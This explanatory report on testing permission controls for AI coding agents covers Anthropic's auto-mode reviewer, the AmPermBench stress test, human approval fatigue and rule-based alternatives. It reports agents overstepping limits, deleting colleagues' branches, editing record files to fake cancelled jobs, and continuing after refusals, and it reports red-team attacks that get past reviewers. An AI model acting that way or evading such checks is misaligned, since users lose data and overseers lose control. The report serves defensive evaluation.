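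The example also shows why testers report the two rates separately rather than as a single accuracy figure. A control that blocked nothing would be right about 99.9 per cent of these calls, while auto mode would be right about only roughly 99.6 per cent.

Mistaken blocks usually do little harm in auto mode because the agent looks for another way to do the task. Anthropic considers a 17 per cent miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had turned off permission prompts altogether, but arguably a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It later compared the automated reviewer with 1,053 paid testers to find out how carefully people review actions.

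### A stress test of the same reviewer

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from auto mode in April. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, covers four tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting unhealthy services and deleting stored files. They wrote 32 requests for each task, 128 in all, varying how specific the request was, how many items it could cover and how much damage a mistake could do. A fixed policy determined which items each request authorised, based on the owner, the ticket number and the environment.

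The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of the 142 that went beyond what the user had authorised, auto mode let 115 run, a false negative rate of 81.0 per cent (95 per cent interval 73.8 to 87.4). It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions. The misses include all 51 unauthorised edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. Authorised or not, edits of this kind made up 93 of the 253 actions, or 36.8 per cent.

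*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) later cited a false negative rate "as high as 81%" straight after Anthropic's 17 per cent. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, and their data show several reasons for the gap.

The results differ mainly because the tests used different kinds of cases. Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues placed authorised and unauthorised items next to each other, so that a colleague's job might differ from the user's by a few characters. The edits that the reviewer never checked explain much less of the difference, since it also missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions (70.3 per cent) among the 160 actions it did check.

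The simulated environment also affected the results, because the agent often edited the environment's record file when it could not find the command it expected. Deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, 49 of them through such edits. Without that task, the miss rate would be 37 out of 58, or about 64 per cent. Many real storage systems do not keep their records in a project file, but the lack of review matters for the projects that do control live infrastructure through files.

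The two tests also define consent differently. In AmPermBench, "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" gives the agent permission to cancel the job. Anthropic tells its reviewer to read a remark such as "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. Some blocks that Ji and colleagues count as mistakes may therefore be what Anthropic intended, which could explain part of the 31.9 per cent false positive rate among the actions the reviewer saw.

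Ji and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus, label the actions, and a person independently checked 50 of them. The two agreed on 44, or 88 per cent. They would have agreed on about 33 per cent by chance, so the agreement score corrected for chance is (0.88 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.82. Reversing all six disputed labels would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points, so labelling errors of that size cannot explain the gap with Anthropic's result.

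In the branch clean-up, auto mode let 17 of 22 unauthorised actions run. It often stopped commands that deleted many branches but rarely stopped one that deleted a single branch belonging to a colleague. Ji and colleagues suggest that the reviewer responds more to the size of an operation than to whether the user authorised its target, although the mix of chores explains part of the pattern. This explanation would fit the reviewer's design, since the reviewer never receives a list of who owns which branch.

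Auto mode made little difference to the final outcome. The agent completed 29.7 per cent of the 128 tasks safely with no permission checks and 32.8 per cent with auto mode, a difference of about four tasks. The results come from one agent model in a simulated environment, with one run per request, so they do not predict auto mode's miss rate in ordinary use. But a company whose staff give vague instructions about shared resources should not assume a miss rate of 17 per cent either. It would learn more by testing the reviewer on requests from its own staff.

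### Cases the authors have not seen

Holding back some examples is the usual protection against tuning a control to its test set, but it works less well if the same people wrote all the examples. Tu and Tu trained a small model to use no more access than a task requires. They changed the agent rather than adding a coded control, but the testing problem is the same. On 500 tasks held out of training, the share of runs that the model completed safely rose from 64.4 to 98.5 per cent. On ToolPrivBench, a benchmark from another team, the trained model used an unnecessarily powerful tool in 45.0 per cent of scenarios, compared with 45.2 per cent for the untrained model. Tu and Tu had included 200 tasks of kinds absent from training, but these used the same simulated environment and conventions as the rest.

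When Anthropic tested auto mode again, it had an outside firm, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, keep the withheld cases. During a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught.

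Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent across all the attacks, including both the withheld ones and those it had studied. The rate for the withheld attacks probably fell by a similar amount. If the old reviewer missed 12 out of 100 withheld attacks, and the new one caught half of those but missed 2 per cent of the other 88, the new one would miss 6 plus nearly 2, or about 8. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. However, Anthropic's own account is the only source for these results, and it gives neither the number of attacks nor the new version's false positive rate, so the reviewer may also have begun to block more harmless work. Anthropic adds that the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted, so the 7 per cent is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

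In another commissioned test, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with hostile instructions in material that the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but a perfect score does not rule out failures. When a test finds no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. That would be 0.4 per cent for 720 independent trials, but ten runs of one scenario are not independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios puts the limit at about 4 per cent.

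The test also shows little about what auto mode contributed, because the latest Claude models resisted nearly all of the attacks without it. On average, only 0.09 per cent succeeded when Claude Code ran without permission checks. The results for OpenAI's Codex show a reviewer's effect more clearly. Attacks on its GPT-5.6 Sol model succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent of the time with Codex's automated reviewer switched on.

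### Testing again after a change

Anthropic's strengthened reviewer missed some attacks that the earlier version had caught. Testers should therefore rerun old cases as well as new ones, because a change that fixes one problem can create another, and a team that retests only the cases it meant to fix will miss the new problem.

Test results can also go out of date when other parts of the system change. Auto mode's reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic tested it in March. The company has since changed the reviewer's rules and the information it receives, so the March error rates are for an earlier version. Anthropic acknowledges that the Trajectory Labs comparison has the same limitation, because OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer after the test.

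However, frequent retesting costs money. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents in restricted environments, used one fixed version of Claude Code for its original runs with Claude models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after those runs, and the fixed version did not work with the new model. Rerunning every earlier test on a newer version of Claude Code would have been expensive, so the researchers used the newer version only for Opus 5 and recorded the exception. That is a reasonable compromise for a benchmark, but a company that relies on a control has more reason to pay for the rerun, at least for its most serious cases.

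Real sessions can supply evidence after release. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3 per cent contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. This favours auto mode, but users had chosen their own modes and may have used them for different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they do not show how often either mode fails overall.

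### Rules that allow too much

Harmful examples can show that a rule is too loose only if one of them gets through. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests directly for permissions that a task does not need. It examines the instruction files that many software projects keep for coding agents. These files may ask an agent to read certain files, run certain tools or contact certain servers. A model translates those requests into separate permissions. The agent then does a task once with all of them, and once more for each permission, with only that one removed.

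Aletheia reports a permission as unnecessary if removing it reduces what the agent can do and the agent's work passes the same tests with and without it. If a rule allows an agent to read one file and also the whole folder that contains it, removing the permission for the file doesn't change what the agent can read, so a successful run wouldn't show that the agent can work without access to the file.

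The method flagged all 314 files that contained malicious instructions and 3 of 85 harmless ones. It took about 44 seconds and cost 22 cents per harmless file. But Shi and colleagues tested only one model on one task, renaming a function. An agent doesn't need permission to contact a release server for that task, but it does need it to publish the software, so a tester would need tasks that cover everything the file is meant to support. An agent that fails without a permission may also have failed for some other reason, so the failure doesn't prove that the permission is necessary. Nor can a person simply delete every permission the method reports as unnecessary, because an agent with two editing tools can work without either one but still needs at least one of them.

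### What a proof covers

Formal verification can show that a program has a stated property for every possible input, whereas tests cover only a sample. A small part of a control may be simple enough to check completely. If matching rules can return "deny", "ask" or "allow", they can produce seven combinations of decisions when at least one rule matches. A tester can check all seven to confirm that the control always applies the strictest decision. Larger programs need a mathematical proof.

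None of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed has such a proof for its enforcement code, though some use formal methods for the policy. For example, ShieldAgent writes policies in temporal logic, which can express the order of events, and MiniScope uses an optimisation program to find the smallest set of permissions needed. Two others, f-secure and FORGE, include formal analyses of their architecture, but these do not show that the finished program follows the design.

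A proof also depends on its assumptions. Shi and colleagues prove that when their method reports a permission as unnecessary, the agent completed the task without the access they removed. They assume, but do not prove, that the sandbox blocks what its configuration forbids and that the tests check the work correctly.

A proof also cannot show that a policy expresses what its author wanted, or that the labels it relies on are right. Yan's simulated "never" rules missed 14 per cent of tools because the model had misclassified them, and a proof that the code applied the rules correctly would not have prevented this.

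### Controls written by AI

Some systems have a model write the control. People can read and test a rule or checking code that the model writes once, like any other program, but if it writes new code for every task, nobody can test each version before it runs. Testers then have to estimate how often the model writes a bad control, much as they would for an automated reviewer. Michael and Roesner do not count such code as deterministic enforcement, because the model may write something different next time and hostile text in its input can influence what it writes.

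A model that chooses permissions for an AI agent can withhold ones the task needs or grant ones it does not. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares models that select the permissions for each task. RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for the purpose, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 per cent of tasks. Claude Haiku, which worked from a few examples, did so in 11 per cent but left more risk from unnecessary permissions. The paper recommends RoBERTa-large if the system only observes, because withholding a permission then blocks nothing, and Claude Haiku if the system enforces its choices and completing tasks matters most. Tu and Tu cite results from AuthBench, another benchmark, in which leading models make both errors.

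A model may also write the tests. Tu and Tu disclose that Codex and Claude Code generated most of their code and test tasks under human supervision. This saves a lot of work, but a model that writes both a control and its tests can make the same mistake in each. If it interprets "ask me before deleting anything in the shared repository" as referring only to files, it may write a rule about files and then 50 tests that delete files. The control will pass all 50 and still let the agent delete every remote branch. A person who writes a few tests from the original sentence, without looking at the rule, is more likely to include one that deletes a branch.

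## How often do people catch a harmful action they are asked to approve?

A rule that requires a person to approve an action prevents harm only if that person notices the danger and refuses. In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, about one person in seven did so. Research on older kinds of automation gives good reason to expect a low figure.

### Why attention fails

Harmful tool calls are rare, and people are bad at spotting rare events. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, which draws on studies of pilots and other operators, describes how people get worse at detecting infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they watch. Suppose one approval prompt in 1,000 concerns a harmful action and a programmer answers 50 prompts a day. The programmer would then see a harmful one about once every 20 working days, in the same format as the harmless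 ones.

Harmful actions are harder to catch when a system is reliable. Operators whose equipment fails once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. No AI agent is that dependable, but an agent that has behaved well for a month gives its user the same sort of evidence that errors are rare. Each time the user approves a prompt and nothing bad happens, it also becomes a little easier to approve the next one without reading it, which is how approval fatigue sets in.

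In the classic review of the subject, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought together two problems that researchers had usually treated separately. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little, typically while other work competes for the operator's attention. Automation bias is an error of judgement in which a person follows an automated aid when it is wrong, or misses a problem because the aid did not point it out. Both affect experts as well as novices. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Reminding staff to read their prompts is therefore unlikely to reduce careless approvals much.

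The review predates AI agents and gives no rate for approval prompts, but the conditions it describes also arise when people supervise agents. A programmer often has other work to do while an agent runs. The agent has already chosen the action, even if the prompt doesn't recommend anything, and approving it is the quickest way to resume the work.

Supervising an agent can also change what a person looks at. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared how people dealt with manipulative website designs when they worked alone and when they supervised a web agent. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising, but they also reported noticing less of it. When asked whether they had noticed it, 66 per cent of answers were "no" under supervision, against 59 per cent when people worked alone. Supervisors narrowed their attention to the path the agent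 took and often avoided a manipulative design without identifying it. A good result under supervision is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor was paying attention.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. They answered Claude Code's permission prompts while working in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did nothing, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

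They blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that the reviewer had allowed. The other two cells of the table follow by subtraction:

```
both blocked it       =   937 − 800             = 137
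                          (check: 143 − 6       = 137)
neither blocked it    = 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6   = 110
```

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the reviewer could have stopped the command, together they would have stopped it in 943 cases, or 89.6 per cent. That is about half a percentage point more than the reviewer would have caught alone, and 76 points more than a person would have.

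If people's mistakes were unrelated to the software reviewer's, people would have caught 13.6 per cent of the 116 harmful commands that the reviewer allowed, or about 16. They caught six, or 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of the commands that the reviewer blocked. The commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people too, and those are the ones where a company would most want a person as backup. But six is a small number, and the 95 per cent interval around the 5 per cent figure runs from about 2 to 11 per cent.

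The testers and the reviewer also judged each command independently of each other. In a product that used both, people would know that software had already approved the action and might look less closely, which would make their contribution even smaller. But they might do better if the software asked them about far fewer actions. Testers blocked the dangerous command about 17 per cent of the time when they met it early in a session, and about 5 per cent of the time after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same however long the session ran.

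That decline is probably due to approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17 and 5 per cent come from different people, not from the same people before and after they tired. The comparison is sound if the command appeared at a random point. Otherwise, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not say how the timing was chosen.

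### How much weight the test can bear

Anthropic published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default for many of its customers, so it was using its own data to defend a product decision. The announcement does not list the dangerous commands. Someone had to decide which commands were clearly dangerous, and the test would overstate the reviewer's accuracy if it consisted of actions that the reviewer's rules already name. In March, the same kind of reviewer missed 17 per cent of Anthropic's own collection of real cases of overreach, compared with 11 per cent in this test.

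The setting probably lowered the testers' score. They had no code of their own to lose and no colleagues to answer to, and they were unlikely to know the project well enough to see what a command would destroy. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and the command was meant to be obvious, so it is hard to say which effect was larger. To match the reviewer, people working on their own projects would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and artificial conditions alone seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

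The announcement gives no figure for how often the testers or the reviewer blocked harmless commands in this study. This matters because a tester or reviewer that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command. For auto mode, the best available figure is the 0.4 per cent false positive rate from Anthropic's test on its employees' ordinary tool calls. That test used different material and an earlier version of the reviewer.

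The study's most important limit is that it measured only people clicking through prompts in the middle of a task. It provides no figure for slower reviews, such as an engineer setting aside ten minutes to examine one change to a live database. Anthropic itself still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the systems that customers depend on. That advice is consistent with the 13.6 per cent only if such reviews are rare and deliberate.

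### What users do with real prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This figure alone can't show that many of them click by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If one prompt in 1,000 concerns a harmful action, a reviewer who refused every harmful action and nothing else would approve 99.9 per cent. Users would then be refusing 30 times as many prompts as that reviewer, but the approval rate doesn't show whether the harmful ones are among them.

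Users of the same product, Claude Code, reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. A plan describes in ordinary prose what the agent intends to do. Rejecting one often means only that the user wants the work done differently, so the two rates do not measure the same thing. Still, the contrast suggests that people read some of what they are asked to approve, and that they push back when the agent shows them something they can understand while they are thinking about the task.

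Many people set up their tools to skip permission prompts. Nearly half of command-line users had an allow rule for shell commands in June 2026, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, according to Anthropic. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62 per cent of users have at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The last figure includes people who only clicked "don't ask again", so it does not mean that 62 per cent of users have given up on review. While bypass mode is on, however, a person has no chance of catching a harmful action at a prompt.

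The burden of prompts leads some users to answer them without reading and others to switch them off. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards switching prompts off. Gusto is a satisfied customer that Anthropic chose as its example.

### Why the flagged sessions do not settle the matter

Planting a command can show what people miss, but not how much harm results. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, described earlier, comes closer to measuring harm. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious unrequested harm, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

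Anthropic took these sessions only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. The grading model scored severity from 0 (a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). A score of 7 or more counted as "serious", but auto mode did better at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Some of the gap could exist because users chose their mode. People who work on live systems may prefer to approve actions by hand because mistakes there do more harm, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

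The flagging raises a less obvious problem, because the percentages depend on how many sessions of each kind the safety systems flag. Suppose the two modes are in fact equally safe, with serious unrequested harm in 63 of every 100,000 sessions. If the safety systems flag 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions, and all the harmful ones are among them, the rate among flagged sessions is 6.3 per cent. If they flag 2,625 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because those sessions run longer and contain more that looks suspicious, the rate is 2.4 per cent:

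```
manual approval:   63 / 1,000  =  6.3%
auto mode:         63 / 2,625  =  2.4%
```

These flagging rates are invented, and the bias could be in the opposite direction. A longer session also gives an agent more chances to do harm, so a count per session may understate auto mode's advantage. The published figures are consistent with a bias in either direction.

The grading could also favour auto mode. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the reviewer's usual mistake was to read a vague phrase as consent. A grading model that made the same mistake would score the resulting harm as requested by the user, and the session would not be counted in the 2.4 per cent. People could check for this by grading a sample without knowing which mode each session had used. To deal with the other problems, Anthropic would have to assign sessions to modes at random and count the harm in all of them, flagged or not.

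### What a prompt lets people see

Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that inattention is only part of the problem. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from software issue trackers, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws. The researchers excluded cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 identified a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

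Failures of user review were a cause in 105 of the reports. In 80, someone had turned on automatic approval, often through what programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed decision. These add up to 111, so six reports involved both. Failures by the model were a cause in 168 reports and failures of the software around it in 218. Many reports had several causes.

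An approval prompt can convey little about the action a user is approving. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace one word with another in a file. The prompt displayed a dense line of shell script that tested whether the file existed, prepared an error message if it did not, made the replacement and then searched the file for both words. The user chose the option that approved the script and told Codex not to ask again about that editing command. A short command can be just as opaque. A request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains, which the prompt does not show.

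Users usually recognise the damage once they can see it. In the reports that made clear when the user found out, 83 per cent of users noticed the harm immediately. But in 40 per cent of the reports where the outcome was known, some or all of the loss was permanent. The 83 per cent figure is probably too high for all such accidents, because people who never notice a missing file do not report it. Still, it suggests that many of these users could have judged a command's effect if the prompt had shown it before the command ran.

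Public reports cannot show how often review fails, because nobody files a report when a person reads a prompt and refuses a bad command. They also do not show that automatic approval is more dangerous than answering prompts. Automatic approval played a part in 28 per cent of the reports, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start without prompts. If both figures described the same users, automatic approval would appear in reports about as often as people use it, but the figures cover different products and periods, so the comparison is inconclusive. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 reports by hand and had an agent label all 290, then reviewed its output themselves.

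### What programmers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Of the 107, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. About a third said they check which file the request names, and a quarter said they look mainly at the command or the title.

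Respondents are sensibly selective about which requests they check closely. More than three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent do so when a request is unexpected. But attention falls with familiarity. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share is higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar things. Another approves requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. A third interviewee reads each request and called the work exhausting.

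This selective attention would catch a command that looks destructive. It would be less likely to catch an ordinary-looking command with a destructive effect, or a deletion that seems to fit the task. In the clean-up of old branches, the user has just asked for a deletion, so a request to delete branches does not seem unusual.

Some practitioners (22.4 per cent) refuse to give blanket permission, preferring to decide each case themselves. However, in Yan's experiment with people who had no software background, 148 overreaching actions went ahead under rules the users had written themselves, and a person had approved 133 of them. A refusal applies to one tool call, although the person may have meant to rule out the whole approach. One practitioner interviewed had turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on with its work. The practitioner could not tell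 whether its later actions respected those refusals.

The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and many were recruited through professional contacts and online forums. Seventy per cent said they pay close attention to permissions. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that testers missed 86 per cent of obvious dangers, even allowing for the differences between the two groups. Some of the 70 per cent may have exaggerated, but people can also sincerely believe they are checking carefully when they are not. One experiment measured how often that happens.

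### Confident and wrong

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail and a comment that exposed the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements or failed on an unusual input. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants reviewed finished work rather than a proposed action, and they had more time and more to look at than an approval prompt allows.

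Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so their confidence was of little use as a warning. The time they took was a better sign. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time would have gone on the repair itself. When they fixed the defect, they also spent more of their time not typing, which fits with reading and thinking. A company that judged its reviewers by how busy they looked could therefore easily misjudge them.

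Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The effect of programming skill qualifies the older finding that experts are also complacent, because skilled programmers still missed defects but were better at recognising what was wrong when they looked. Review could therefore get worse if people lose their programming skill by delegating the work.

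Seeing the agent fail made people more alert, but apparently not for long. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but there was still a drop after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. Overall, participants were no better at finding silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

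## What are the alternatives to approving every action, and do they work?

People miss many of the harmful actions they are asked to approve, so companies have looked for ways to send fewer approval prompts or improve them. They can have people set rules in advance, ask them only about actions that need a person's judgement, show them what an action would lead to, or let the agent run while somebody watches. Researchers have tested advance rules and improved prompts with people. The evidence for sending fewer prompts comes largely from a simulation, and that for watching the agent comes from usage records.

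### Rules set in advance

A "never" rule does not depend on anybody's attention when the agent acts. The user decides once, before work starts, to forbid deletion, and the software then blocks every deletion it recognises. But people have to be willing to write such rules, and programmers often write rules that allow too much. Yan tested whether people without software backgrounds would do better with rules in plain language.

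The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of travel preparations. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport, buying travel insurance, buying a lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, announcing the trip publicly, reading the user's bank transactions and reading private messages.

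One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which let eight actions run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. Before the day began, the remaining participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five of the required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

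| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the action and the order of events, Yan estimates the gap at 20.1 percentage points relative to approving every action (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points relative to automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included.

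The rules failed mostly because they postponed the decision. Of the 140 rules, 114 said "ask", 16 said "never" and 10 said "allow". The overreaching actions then went as follows:

```
35 people × 7 overreaching actions           = 245

a "never" rule blocked the action            =  31
an "allow" rule let it run                   =  15
an "ask" rule sent it to the participant     = 199
     the participant refused                 =  66
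     the participant approved                = 133

ran in total:  133 + 15 = 148 of 245 (60%)
```

People had good reason to choose "ask", because the categories were broad. A rule against spending money would have stopped the lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport. Someone who chose "never" for all four categories would have blocked all seven overreaching actions and six of the 11 required ones. But the broad categories don't fully explain people's choices. Before the task, participants said how the assistant should handle two examples from each category. In 22 cases a participant gave the same firm answer, "allow" or "never", to both examples, but participants chose the matching rule in only 11 of those cases.

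It is harder to explain why the rule-writers approved so much when the prompts came. The comparison of 66.8 with 40.3 per cent is somewhat unfair, because people who would have refused an action could block it with a "never" rule and so never saw the prompt. But that can't explain the overall result, since 60 per cent of all overreach in this group ran, compared with 40 per cent in the group that approved every action. Yan recruited some rule-writers later to enlarge the group, but that doesn't explain the result either. Among the participants whom the software assigned at random, the gap was 25 points, although only 16 of them were rule-writers.

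People who have just written rules may feel that they have already taken care of safety, but the experiment did not test this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so the rule-writers did not feel less protected. In an earlier study of 12 people, Dissanayake and colleagues likewise found that users could describe lapses in their oversight but might not recognise them as they happened.

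Participants also approved actions of a kind that they had said, before the task, the assistant should never take. The "ask" rules sent them 56 such overreaching actions, and they approved 24. Yan suggests showing users examples of what an "ask" rule would send back to them, and turning repeated approvals into narrower rules, such as one that allows messages to a particular person. Neither idea has been tested yet, but both would push users towards rules that allow or block actions without asking them.

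### Fewer and better-chosen prompts

Software can also select which actions are worth a person's attention and let the rest run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five criteria for this choice. A person should approve irreversible or expensive actions. Actions that affect other people or outside systems deserve more scrutiny, and so do actions the agent has not taken before in the same setting. The agent should also ask when it is unsure what the user meant.

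Asking only about irreversible actions would remove nearly all prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8 per cent of the actions its customers' agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible. However, a model judged which actions were irreversible, and Anthropic could not see how separate actions combined. Reversibility is also a poor guide to privacy, because reading private messages cannot be undone. The *Guide* counts reading files among the reversible actions that generally need no approval, but two of the seven overreaching actions in Yan's experiment involved only reading.

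Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens to a reviewer who receives too many prompts. A program called a guard scores the risk of each action from 0 to 100. It lets actions below a threshold run and sends the rest to the reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, *r*, is the chance of catching a harmful action, and it depends on how many actions the reviewer has had to judge:

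```
r(ℓ) = max( 0.2,  1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C) )

ℓ = number of actions sent to the reviewer so far
C = the reviewer's capacity
```

The reviewer catches every harmful action up to capacity. Each review beyond that lowers the chance of catching a harmful action by two percentage points, until it levels off at 20% after 40 extra reviews.

Turan ran this model on 125 actions by coding agents, having labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. Raising the guard's threshold means that more harmful actions run without review, while lowering it wears out the reviewer. The best result was always somewhere short of sending everything:

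| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Harmful actions that run at that share | Harmful actions that run if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan tested no human reviewers. The result follows from the formula, which assumes that reviewers get steadily worse, so a long enough queue is bound to do harm. The formula also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes and a tired one never recovers. The percentages are therefore no guide to how many prompts a real company should send. The model still shows that the guard matters as much as the reviewer. On these deliberately hard cases, the guard could catch the harmful actions only by also sending nearly every harmless one to the reviewer.

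An invented example shows what the formula implies for a queue of prompts. Suppose an agent requests the same three harmful actions in both cases, spaced evenly among 20 prompts and then among 200, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25:

```
                          20 prompts         200 prompts
position of the harmful
actions                   6, 12, 18          60, 120, 180
chance of catching each   1.0, 1.0, 1.0      0.3, 0.2, 0.2
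expected catches          3.0 of 3           0.7 of 3
```

Real reviewers miss dangerous commands from the start. Anthropic's testers blocked 17 per cent of them early on and 5 per cent after 50 prompts. At those rates, reviewers would be expected to catch about 0.5 harmful actions with 20 prompts and 0.15 with 200. Reviewers with the shorter queue still catch about three times as many, but they miss five out of six. For reviewers like these, the number of harmful actions the software blocks by itself matters more than the number of prompts it removes.

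The example also assumes that the software removed 180 harmless prompts and kept all three harmful ones. If it let one harmful action run without asking, the reviewer could catch at most two. With either set of rates, the result would still be better than with the long queue.

Yan's automated-review group provides a small test of whether people refuse more overreaching actions when they answer fewer prompts. Its members answered ten prompts instead of 18, and the ten included every overreaching action. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight in the group that was asked about every action, though some of the extra time may be because the automated reviewer had already handled the easy cases. They approved 46 per cent of the overreaching actions, and having fewer prompts did not lead them to refuse more. Eighteen prompts in a few minutes are probably too few to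 tire anybody, so this result does not contradict Turan. But it suggests that a shorter queue won't help much when people approve an action because it seems useful.

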